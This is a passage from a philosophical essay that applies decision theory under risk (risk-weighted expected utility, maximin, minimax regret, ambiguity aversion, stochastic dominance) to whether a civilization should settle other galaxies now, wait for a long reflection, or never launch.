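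Pettigrew then argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose this way. In his example, the leader of eight hikers roped together can't consult the others and must decide whether to climb a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks she should go down, because when a choice could harm other people, the more cautious among them should get extra weight. Buchak goes further and holds that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, as with future people, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a driver who finds that the seatbelts are broken needs his passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to arrive late because he stopped to fix them. The example fits a launch well, since waiting is like stopping to fix the seatbelts.

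Pettigrew's result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to other assumptions. With the p^1.5 function, it fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also fails quite easily if both charities spend some of their money on making a surviving civilization better. The result is harder to overturn with more risk-averse functions. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction and says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw. He hopes readers will think harder about how attitudes to risk should enter moral decisions.

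For a civilization that can decide not to expand, the argument supports staying home better than it supports extinction. Staying home avoids misery on a cosmic scale without ending anyone's life. It doesn't remove the danger, because Pettigrew's miserable future involves only 10 billion people at a time, and Earth could hold them. But their suffering would be a tiny fraction of what settlers could cause in billions of galaxies. Pettigrew notes that counting the extra people who might live beyond Earth strengthens his result.

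### Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each step in the argument that other people's caution about risk supports hastening extinction. They first ask why a chooser should consider anyone else's attitude to risk. If a person's attitude to risk expresses only her own judgment about how to pursue her goals, someone who wants to promote her interests has little reason to adopt it, unless he is her legal proxy or elected representative.

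A person's attitude to risk might instead reflect what is truly good for her, but they show that this creates a problem. Suppose Ann and Bob would each prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 1 percent chance of a large benefit, a 1 percent chance of nothing and a 98 percent chance of the small one. Each would also prefer a 1 percent chance of the large benefit to a 2 percent chance of the small one. Buchak's theory allows both preferences. One policy gives Ann the sure benefit and Bob the 1 percent chance of the large one. The other gives Ann the gamble and Bob the 2 percent chance of the small benefit. Both people prefer the first policy. But the policies can be arranged so that, however things turn out, they produce the same two outcomes and differ at most in who gets which. An impartial judge would therefore find the policies equally good, which is hard to accept if the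 first is in everyone's interest.

They also explain the hiking case differently, arguing that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk. It seems a better account than Pettigrew's, but it doesn't make a launch any easier to justify, since the settlers' descendants can't consent either.

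Their second objection is that a choice can determine which future people exist and how those people feel about risk. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who would grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child who is certain to be fairly content but would grow up bold. Either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child it affects, because the cautious child's attitude implies that she should have waited and the bold child's implies that she should have gambled.

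One remedy is to judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people it would create, but there seems to be good reason not to. Under this rule, parents should raise a child in a city that makes children bold rather than a suburb that makes them cautious, even if the suburb is slightly more pleasant and the risks are otherwise the same. A civilization could also make a reckless expedition acceptable by designing settlers who don't mind danger.

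These two objections don't affect someone who is risk-averse on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply to her that hastening extinction is probably a poor way to prevent misery. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes happy or mediocre futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. A voluntary end to humanity would require nearly everyone to cooperate, and violent attempts could leave survivors in a much worse world. Working directly against permanent tyranny or factory farming is more practical and would also help people now alive.

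This reply is persuasive about extinction but weaker as an argument against never launching. A civilization can stay home without violence, and doing so removes most of the danger at once. Working directly on the danger, through reflection and safeguards, is better only if it makes a bad future unlikely enough or lets the civilization reliably tell when to cancel the launch.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find that risk aversion can count against waiting to gain new powers. They imagine two planets, each with a 70 percent chance of utopia, worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of dystopia, worth −100. With the squared function this gamble scores −2, so the people on one planet decide to die out, either now or later. If they wait, they have an even chance of discovering how to reach the other planet and prevent the gamble there too. But waiting scores −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out at once,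 because it cuts the weight on utopia by three-quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12, and the weight on dystopia by less than half, from 0.51 to about 0.28.

The base example doesn't have this problem. If a civilization cancelled half of all launches at random, its score would rise from −0.10 to −0.075, and cancelling the right ones would raise it much more. A civilization that was waiting in the hope of stopping other people's launches might have the problem.

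### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the base example, the worst outcome is −1 for launching now and −0.9998 for launching after a million years, when slightly fewer galaxies are within reach. The worst outcome of never launching is 0, so someone who follows maximin never launches. She sees little difference between launching now and launching later, since both can end badly, and she ignores whether the chance of a bad end is one in ten or one in a trillion. If she had to launch eventually, she would wait until only the Local Group was within reach, because there would be fewer galaxies to ruin.

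Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it ignores every outcome except the worst. Maximin also favours staying home only if doing so is safe. If aliens or a breakaway group might settle the galaxies just as badly, staying home could also end at −1.

An option's regret in a given state of the world is how far it falls short of the best option in that state. Under minimax regret, the chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table gives the regrets in the base example and adds a fourth option, in which an error-free review decides after the wait whether to launch.

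| What is true | Launch now | Wait, then launch regardless | Wait for a perfect review | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A launch would go well, now or later | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| A launch would be bad now but worth 0 later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A launch would be bad, now or later | 1 | 0.9998 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1 |

Under minimax regret, waiting wins easily if the review is perfect. Never launching does no better than launching now, because missing the best future is as regrettable as causing the bad one. But reflection might corrupt good values, so that a launch would go well now but badly later. A perfect review would then cancel the later launch, and the civilization would have a regret of 1 for not launching at once. A single possible state of this kind, however improbable, is enough to make waiting for the review only as good as never launching.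 Buchak objects that minimax regret, like maximin, ignores too much, because it considers only the largest regret.

### Unknown probabilities and precaution

The probabilities in the base example are only illustrations, and the real ones are unknown. Many people dislike unknown probabilities more than ordinary risk, where the probabilities are known. For example, they would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture of the two. Philosophers and economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. A common way to apply it is to judge each option by its lowest expected value across the probabilities that seem credible.

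Suppose the chance of the bad future could be anything from 2 to 40 percent, while the chance of the best one is 30 percent. The lowest expected value of launching now is then 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. If waiting would halve the danger, whatever its size, the lowest expected value of launching afterwards is 0.1, ignoring lost galaxies, so waiting is better than launching now or staying home, which is worth 0. But if waiting might instead raise the danger by half, its lowest expected value is −0.3, and staying home is best. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours waiting only if people understand the effects of waiting better than the danger of launching now.

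Risk aversion may be a better reason for caution than ambiguity. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this view of the precautionary principle, whose strong version requires people to act against a serious harm they can't rule out. If researchers established that the chance of the bad future was exactly 10 percent, the ambiguity would disappear, but a cautious civilization would have as much reason to wait as before. It doesn't need exact figures either, because with the squared function, people who put the danger at 5 percent agree with those who put it at 50 percent that launching now is worse than staying home.

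Buchak objects to the strong precautionary principle mainly because it overlooks what precautions require us to give up. In her climate example, an industrious policy has a 5 percent chance of disaster, worth −10,000 to future people, and is otherwise worth 500 to them. A cautious policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent but is otherwise worth 0. A risk-neutral person prefers the industrious policy, at −25 against −100. A risk-averse person with r(p) = p^2.5 scores the policies at about −764 and −248, and so prefers the cautious one, but would not if it required giving up enough. Delaying a launch is far easier to accept because it gives up so little.

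In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower precautionary principle that borrows from John Rawls's defence of maximin. It applies only when people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so that wild speculation can't trigger the principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that the principle captures our intuitions about the central cases of precaution, and argues that a handful of different practices from navigation capture them better.

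Gardiner's conditions fit the choice between waiting and launching now fairly well. The probabilities are unreliable, a launch could go terribly wrong, and launching a thousand years earlier gains only one part in 5 million. The conditions fit the choice between launching and never launching much less well, because a civilization that never launches gives up every good future in other galaxies. The second condition is to care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and only someone who thought those futures added little would meet it, perhaps because they think there is a low limit on how good things can be. Waiting also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it does only if the civilization can cancel the launch and is safe in the meantime. If a brutal regime could seize power during the wait, then waiting could have an unacceptable result too.

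### Risk in the difference one makes

All of these rules concern how well the world goes, but many people who want to do good think instead about the difference they personally make. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that being risk-averse about that difference is hard to reconcile with benevolence.

In one of their examples, a coin toss decides how well the world will go if an agent does nothing:

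| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if she chooses B | 10 | 21 |

Option A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal chances, and option B leaves it at 10 or 21 with equal chances. B is better for anyone who cares how the world goes, however cautious they are. But A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B makes a difference of 0 or 21. When she applies the squared function to these differences, A scores 10 and B scores 5.25, so she chooses A. Her choice violates stochastic dominance, which rules out choosing an option when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

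Two such people can also work against their shared purpose. Suppose each can either save nearly two lives for certain or gamble on saving four or none, and that exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If both gamble, they will save four lives in total. But each prefers the safe option because his own gamble might save no one, so together they save slightly fewer than four. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences can't come from pure benevolence, not that they are immoral.

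This kind of risk aversion makes precautions unattractive, because they usually make no difference. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that aliens will fill the empty galaxies with a future worth −1. A human launch would keep them out but would certainly lead to a future worth −0.2. With the squared function, staying home scores −0.51 and launching scores −0.2, so an ordinary risk-averse person launches. But for someone who is averse to risk in the difference she makes, launching will probably make things worse by 0.2. It scores −0.2 + 0.3² = −0.11, which is below zero, so she does nothing.

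Her view of waiting depends on what she counts as doing nothing. If it means staying home, the default world is worth 0, and her scores match those under ordinary risk aversion. If it means launching on schedule, waiting will most likely achieve nothing, and she approves of a million-year delay only if it lowers the chance of the bad future by at least one percentage point. A risk-neutral person requires only 1 in 25,000. An ordinary risk-averse person with the squared function would choose the later launch even if it brought no improvement, because she gives launching a negative score and the later launch reaches fewer galaxies. It is hard to see why so much should depend on which option counts as the default.

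### Waiting or never launching

The next table applies the rules to the base example, in which the wait halves the danger.

| Rule | If a launch must follow the wait | If the civilization can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Wait | Wait |
| Risk-weighted, squared function | Never launch | Wait |
| Maximin | Never launch | Never launch, unless the review can't fail |
| Minimax regret | Wait, by a tiny margin | Wait, if neither reflection nor the review can go wrong |
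| Ambiguity aversion | Wait, if it reliably lowers the danger | Wait, on the same condition |
| Gardiner's principle | Unclear, since both launches could be unacceptable | Wait, if the civilization is safe meanwhile |
| Difference-making, squared function, staying home as default | Never launch | Wait |
| Difference-making, squared function, launching as default | Wait | Wait |

None of these rules favours launching now. For a moderately risk-averse person, the choice between waiting and never launching depends on how much she trusts the civilization to call off a launch if reflection ends in dispute. With the squared function, waiting is better than never launching even if there is an 80 percent chance that people would ignore the dispute and launch anyway. With the p^2.5 function, which is close to the most cautious that Buchak considers reasonable, waiting is better only if that chance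 is below about 10 percent.

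## Whether waiting is close to dominant

If waiting were better than launching in every possible outcome, people could agree to wait without first agreeing on how likely the bad futures are, how much suffering matters or how much risk is acceptable. Waiting comes close to meeting that standard if the wait itself is safe.

### Three tests for dominance

One option dominates another state by state if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Waiting does not dominate launching now, because if a launch would go well today and just as well after a million years of reflection, launching now yields 1 and waiting yields 0.9998.

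First-order stochastic dominance, introduced in the discussion of difference-making, compares only the chances of reaching each level of value and ignores which state produces which result. In the base example, launching now yields a value of 1 with probability 0.3, −1 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Waiting a million years halves the chance of the bad future and loses 0.02 percent of the galaxies.

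| Level of value | Chance of reaching it by launching now | Chance of reaching it by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.9998 | 90% | 100% |
| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.9998 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Waiting fails only in the last row, where any delay would fail, however short or useful, because it puts at least a few galaxies out of reach.

Second-order stochastic dominance allows gains low on the scale to make up for losses higher up. To test for it, start at the bottom and multiply the width of each stretch of the scale by the difference between the two chances. The result counts as positive where waiting has the better chance and negative where launching does:

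- from −1 to −0.9998: 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.00002
- from −0.9998 to 0: 0.9998 × 0.05 = 0.04999
- from 0 to 0.9998: no difference
- from 0.9998 to 1: 0.0002 × (−0.3) = −0.00006

The running total rises to 0.05001 and ends at 0.04995, which is also how much waiting raises the expected value. The total never falls below zero, so waiting passes the test. Every risk-averse or risk-neutral person who maximises expected utility therefore prefers waiting to launching, whatever their degree of risk aversion. So does anyone who gives the bad future a moral weight above 1, or who uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule with the squared function or any other function in the earlier table.

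### Almost dominance

Only risk-seekers might still prefer to launch. We can use a test from finance to see how many of them would. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, consider a choice between one dollar for certain and a 99 percent chance of a million dollars. They expect everyone to take the gamble. But the gamble does not dominate the certain dollar by either the first-order or the second-order test, because someone could in theory value the first dollar and have no use for more.

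Their solution is to measure how badly an option fails the first-order test. They take the area in which it has the worse chance and divide it by the whole area between the two distributions. They call the result ε (epsilon). For waiting it is

ε = 0.00006 / (0.05001 + 0.00006) ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1 percent. For the million-dollar gamble it is about one part in 99 million, so waiting is a much less extreme case.

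Leshno and Levy proved that an option with a given ε is better for everyone whose marginal utility (the utility that a little more value adds) varies by a factor of no more than 1/ε − 1 across the scale. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, confirmed this rule but found a counterexample to a companion rule for risk-averse people. For waiting, the factor is about 830. To prefer launching, a person would have to care at least 830 times as much, per unit of value, about the last 0.02 percent of the galaxies as about how bad the future is when it is worse than nothing.

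Such a person might care enormously about getting every last galaxy, which seems eccentric, or she might care very little about how much worse than nothing a future is. Someone who thinks a universe of torment is no worse than an empty one values launching at 0.3 and waiting at 0.29994, so she launches. Many people find it natural to treat an empty universe as the worst case, so we can't dismiss her as easily as the person who wants only one dollar.

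No fact determines how small ε has to be. Leshno and Levy suggest setting the threshold by experiment, raising the top prize in a gamble until, say, 95 percent of people choose the gamble. They use 0.5 percent as an illustration for investors, and ε for waiting is well below that.

The figure depends heavily on what waiting achieves. If 1,000 years of reflection halved the danger, ε would fall to about one part in 830,000. If a million years of reflection lowered the chance of the bad future by five percentage points but also lowered the chance of the best future by one, ε would rise to about 17 percent. If those million years changed only the number of reachable galaxies, ε would be 75 percent, and launching would be the better option for most people.

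### What can go wrong during the wait

All of these results assume that nothing happens to the civilization while it thinks. Suppose there is some chance that the wait ends badly, and let x be the value of the future that then follows. In the base example, waiting safely is worth about 0.25 and launching now 0.2, so the chance that cancels the advantage of waiting is

break-even chance = 0.05 / (0.25 − x)

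For extinction, x is 0 and the break-even chance is 20 percent. If someone else fills the same galaxies with a future worth −1, the break-even chance is 4 percent, and at −10 it is about 0.5 percent. Each percentage point of risk of a hostile expansion worth −1 therefore reduces the advantage of waiting as much as five points of extinction risk.

Losing galaxies over a million years of waiting reduces expected value as much as a 0.02 percent chance of extinction or a 0.004 percent chance of the hostile expansion. Keeping the risks that low for a million years seems implausible, so they will almost certainly matter more than the lost galaxies. The next table spreads the break-even chances over waits of different lengths, assuming that each wait would halve the danger.

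| Length of wait | Yearly chance of extinction that cancels the gain | Yearly chance of a hostile expansion that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 45 | 1 in 245 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 24,500 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 24.5 million |

Even in the 1,000-year row, the yearly chance of hostile expansion that cancels the gain is about 200,000 times the share of galaxies lost each year. A civilization deciding how quickly to reflect should therefore think mainly about its own safety and hardly at all about the galaxies it loses by waiting.

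Only the danger that waiting adds should count against it. Early settlers could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, so launching reduces some risks of extinction. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that if most of the risks are local, a civilization that sits in one place contemplating them might make them worse. The risk that a rival launches first counts against waiting only if the rival's prospects are worse than the civilization's own are today. If the expansion of either were worth 0.2 on average, losing the race would be no worse than launching now. But people who launch in defiance of a ban are likely to be those who see the least danger in launching, so it would be rash to assume that their prospects are average.

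Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, guesses that 80 to 93 percent of large catastrophes from engineered diseases or nuclear war would delay space settlement without preventing it. Suppose nine in ten civilizations recover from a collapse and then launch with prospects as good as today's. By the formula above, waiting remains the better choice unless the chance of a collapse during the wait is more than 71 percent. If the recovered civilization were crueller and its launch were worth −0.1, the limit would fall to about 15 percent. Gloor thinks a second attempt would probably go worse than the first, though he isn't very confident.

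Waiting keeps its second-order dominance over launching for any chance of extinction during the wait up to 20 percent, so all risk-averse people would still prefer to wait. This is because extinction replaces some good futures with empty ones but adds none that are worse than empty. People who are more than slightly risk-averse would accept an even higher chance. With the squared function, launching now scores below an empty future, so waiting would score higher even if it were certain to end in extinction (leaving aside the harm to those who die).

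If the rival's expansion is hostile and its future is valued at −1, waiting keeps second-order dominance up to the same 4 percent chance as before. But no amount of risk aversion can raise the limit above about 5.3 percent, because beyond that point waiting makes a bad future more likely than launching does. If the rival's future could be worse than anything a launch today could lead to, waiting loses second-order dominance however small the chance, since an extremely cautious person might care about that possibility more than everything else.

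Almost dominance is much more fragile than an advantage in expected value. A 1 percent chance of extinction raises ε from 0.1 percent to almost 6 percent. To keep ε below 1 percent, the combined chance of extinction and hostile expansion must stay below about 0.15 percent.

### Who would use the option to stop

Much of the case for waiting depends on the freedom to call off a launch that turns out to be a bad idea. Gloor thinks people rely on this freedom too much. He was responding to the argument that humanity should focus on avoiding extinction because its wiser descendants can always decide against settling space. He argues that if careful, open-minded altruists control the future, most of the bad futures are already ruled out. Following the argument would therefore ensure that people act on a concern for suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". He expects most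 future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return before anyone compassionate is in charge.

Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, argues that the option to stop has value only if a future civilization can change course and would want to if its prospects looked bad. But a civilization that meets both requirements is wise, powerful and well coordinated, and its future would probably be good anyway.

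Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a little progress isn't enough. To refrain from expanding for moral reasons, people would need good values, an accurate idea of what expansion would be like, and the willingness to give up a large economic gain. They would also have to make sure that none of them launched. If ten groups could build ships, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of respecting a decision to stay home, the chance that all ten would respect it would be about 60 percent.

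A small change to the base example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose that of the 10 percent chance of the bad future, 8 points come from indifferent people ending up in control and 2 from careful people making a mistake. The indifferent don't reflect, however long they have. Even if reflection and the option to cancel removed all the danger from the careful, waiting would be worth only 0.22, compared with 0.2 for launching now. That advantage is less than half as large as before. A 9 percent chance of extinction would now eliminate it, and so would a 1.6 percent chance of hostile expansion.

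The objection matters more for the choice between waiting and never launching. If the bad future were worth −10, launching now would be worth −0.7 and waiting −0.5, because careful people could remove only 2 of the 10 points. Waiting would still be better than launching now, but both would be far worse than never launching.

One reply is that the objection was meant for a different decision. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post that collects several versions of the objection, complained that its title could mislead people into thinking that keeping options open is useless in general. Gloor and the others were asking whether to prevent extinction, which keeps every kind of future possible, including those run by the indifferent. A civilization deciding whether to launch already exists. If it doesn't wait, the same people will launch with less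 knowledge, so even an option they would use only sometimes improves their choice. DiGiovanni, quoted in the same post, warns that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilizations could severely limit their ability to cooperate in preventing suffering. This strengthens the reply, because any chance of a joint decision to stop is greatest before anyone leaves.

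The option also has more value if the main uncertainty is about morality. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that someone who trusts future people, but isn't sure whether happiness can make up for suffering, gains a lot by letting them decide, while someone who fears that future people won't care gains nothing. In their own model, the value of the future has a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option to stop is worth 0.07. If that value followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a perfectly reliable option would be worth about 0.22, so 0.07 is roughly a third of the maximum. It seems reasonable to see the option as worth having but not something to count on.

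Gloor doesn't think the option is worthless either. He thinks even a careful civilization would have some dangers left to reduce, and its discoveries could change how we see those dangers. He also suggests that if many people come, after long reflection, to value creating happiness, their future may contain more of what they value than we would now expect.

But reflection by people with bad values may not help. Another commenter on the collected objections imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause to consider whether to make them green or blue. The commenter thinks that humans in control of the future could, even after careful thought, accept terrible suffering for the sake of great happiness or endorse harsh retribution. Anyone who expects this has a reason to want different people in charge, because giving the same people more time wouldn't resolve the concern.

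### Who would enforce the wait

Someone has to stop the people who don't want to wait, and Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that this would take a world government. The passages in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* describe how the wait might become permanent. People would grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it, and the regime might last forever.

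The reference entry *Long reflection* reports a related criticism: to organise the wait, people would have to make large and irreversible decisions about global government, space and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions the wait was supposed to postpone. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that limits on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. If so, a strict wait might not improve anyone's values, and the argument for it would then fail even if no catastrophe occurred.

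A regime that permanently banned expansion into space would leave the rest of the universe empty, so on the scale used here it would count about the same as extinction. Waiting would still have the higher expected value unless the chance of such a regime was above 20 percent. It would be worse if the power enforcing the wait later abandoned it and expanded under its own bad values, and a 4 percent chance of that would cancel the advantage of waiting. A 5 percent chance of extinction, a 5 percent chance of a permanent ban and a 2 percent chance that the enforcers launch a future worth −1 would together also cancel it.

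Some commenters on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* agree with Hanson that the idea is impractical, while others think the alternatives are worse. One suggested a less strict wait, in which people could keep making changes that are very hard to reverse, so long as they kept searching for the truth and banned only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another answered that reversibility depends on how much effort we allow, and that with enough effort perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible. This is a good objection to the general principle, but it is weaker against a ban on launches to other galaxies, because beyond a certain distance no amount of effort would bring the ships back.

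Hanson accepts that people could perhaps hold back a few kinds of change temporarily while they thought about the most important decisions. A ban on distant launches could fit that description. Its enforcers would need to watch every place from which a ship could leave, but they wouldn't need to control how anyone lived, worked or changed their mind. According to a further comment, such a ban could be easier to keep than some others. Nobody could hold back a cure for ageing for 1,000 years, because everyone wants it for themselves, but people might hold back a technology that is very expensive and offers its owners no clear benefit. Ships to other galaxies are like that today. If they became cheap enough for a small sect to build, a ban would need far more intrusive policing.

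A civilization could deal with the veto by agreeing that the ban will end on a fixed date unless a large majority renews it. But then a launch would go ahead even if reflection had ended in dispute. In the base example this does little harm, since launching after the wait is worth 0.25 even if nobody can cancel. If the bad future is worth −10, it does great harm, because nearly all the value of waiting then comes from being able to cancel. Hanson's problem is therefore hardest for people who fear the worst futures, since they need a ban that can last indefinitely.

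### Between launching and staying put

For a civilization worried about these hazards, the simplest compromise between sending ships everywhere and sending none is to settle the solar system. Light reaches the outer planets in a few hours, so they are well within Kohler's estimated limit of six light-months for a government. Settlers could survive a disaster on Earth and would still be close enough for others to see what they were doing.

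Settling the nearest stars would give more protection against extinction but less control. If the settlers of a hundred star systems, out of about 10^22, went wrong but never expanded further, the loss would be negligible. The danger is that one of these settlements would launch ships of its own. Since hostile expansion, valued at −1, would lose five times as much value as extinction, nearby settlement is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than five times as much as it raises the chance of a breakaway launch. If it cut the chance of extinction during the wait from 10 percent to 2 percent, it would be worth a rise of up to 1.6 percentage points in the chance of a breakaway. Nearby settlement might therefore suit a civilization that mainly fears a plague better than one that mainly fears factions.

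A third possibility is for a civilization to send out probes that claim distant galaxies and keep rivals away, but otherwise do nothing until they receive instructions. By Ord's reasoning, a message sent 1,000 years after the probes would still reach nearly all of them. The civilization could therefore reflect while losing few galaxies, and if it died out before deciding, the galaxies would remain as they were.

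The plan's weakness is that the probes must obey for billions of years, far from anyone who could check on them. If they fail and produce a future worth −1, the civilization has in effect launched under mistaken values. Saving the galaxies that a million-year delay would lose justifies at most a 1 in 25,000 chance of such a failure. For a 1,000-year delay the limit is 1 in 25 million, so saving galaxies is a poor reason to send probes.

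Keeping rivals out is a better reason to send probes early. If the probes could do this perfectly, sending them would be worthwhile whenever their chance of failing was lower than the chance of a hostile expansion without them. But probes that can defend a galaxy are weapons, so Torres's security dilemma applies to them. Other groups couldn't be sure that the probes were only guarding the galaxies for later, so they might hurry to send their own, and a race could start before any reflection had begun.

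A step is reversible only if an order to stop will arrive and the people or machines that receive it will obey. Telescopes, studies of consciousness, trials of self-governing settlements within the solar system and tests of obedient machines easily meet both conditions. Claiming a distant galaxy is reversible only if someone has already worked out how to build machines that stay obedient, and that would take a civilization time.

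### When waiting is nearly dominant

Suppose we call waiting nearly dominant if ε is below 1 percent, which means it is better for everyone whose marginal utility varies by a factor of no more than 99. In the base example, waiting meets this standard over launching now if all of the following are true:

- Some of the futures that a launch could lead to are worse than an empty universe.
- Reflection lowers the chance of those futures by far more than the share of galaxies lost, and doesn't make the best future noticeably less likely.
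- Extinction, permanent stagnation and expansion by someone worse have a combined chance of no more than about 0.15 percent.

Risk-averse people can accept much higher hazards, as long as waiting still has the higher expected value and can't end worse than launching could.

The third condition is very demanding. Over 1,000 years, it allows a yearly hazard of about 1 in 670,000, and probably only a civilization that had already overcome its worst dangers could achieve that. Over ten years, it allows about 1 in 6,700. A civilization with higher hazards may still be right to wait, but waiting is then an ordinary bet that depends on its estimates, and reasonable people can disagree about whether to take it.

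Waiting never comes as close to dominating a decision not to launch at all. If nobody launches and the galaxies stay empty, the result is certain to be 0. A civilization that waits and then launches regardless has a 5 percent chance of a future close to −1. That chance rules out second-order dominance, and even a chance of one in a trillion would do so, because a sufficiently risk-averse person would still prefer the certain 0.

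In this comparison, ε is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3), or about 14 percent, and the corresponding factor is 6. As we saw earlier, 6 is also the weight on the bad future at which launching after the wait stops being better than never launching. If the civilization launches only when reflection ends in agreement, ε falls to about 3 percent and the factor rises to 30.

Better reviews could lower ε further, but a small ε means less here because of the people it leaves out. Those who prefer launching to waiting must care hundreds of times more about the last few galaxies than about how terrible the future might be, or not mind how far below zero its value falls. People need only think that misery matters much more than happiness to prefer staying home to waiting, and many thoughtful people do think so. Those who think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering will prefer staying home as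 long as any chance of such suffering remains.

The objection to waiting would disappear only if the wait had no hazards of its own and the review that followed could never approve a bad launch. Waiting would then be at least as good as never launching in every state, and better in some.

The comparison also changes if staying home doesn't keep the galaxies empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, which has hundreds of millions of years left, or aliens could arrive. They expect such settlers to produce less good for each unit of bad than humans would, by our standards. If never launching left a 10 percent chance that someone else would create a future worth −1, and a human launch after the wait would keep them out, waiting would be better at every level of value. But they also think that beings with very different aims would often leave a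 universe close to neutral by our standards, in which case staying home would be worth about the same as if the galaxies stayed empty.
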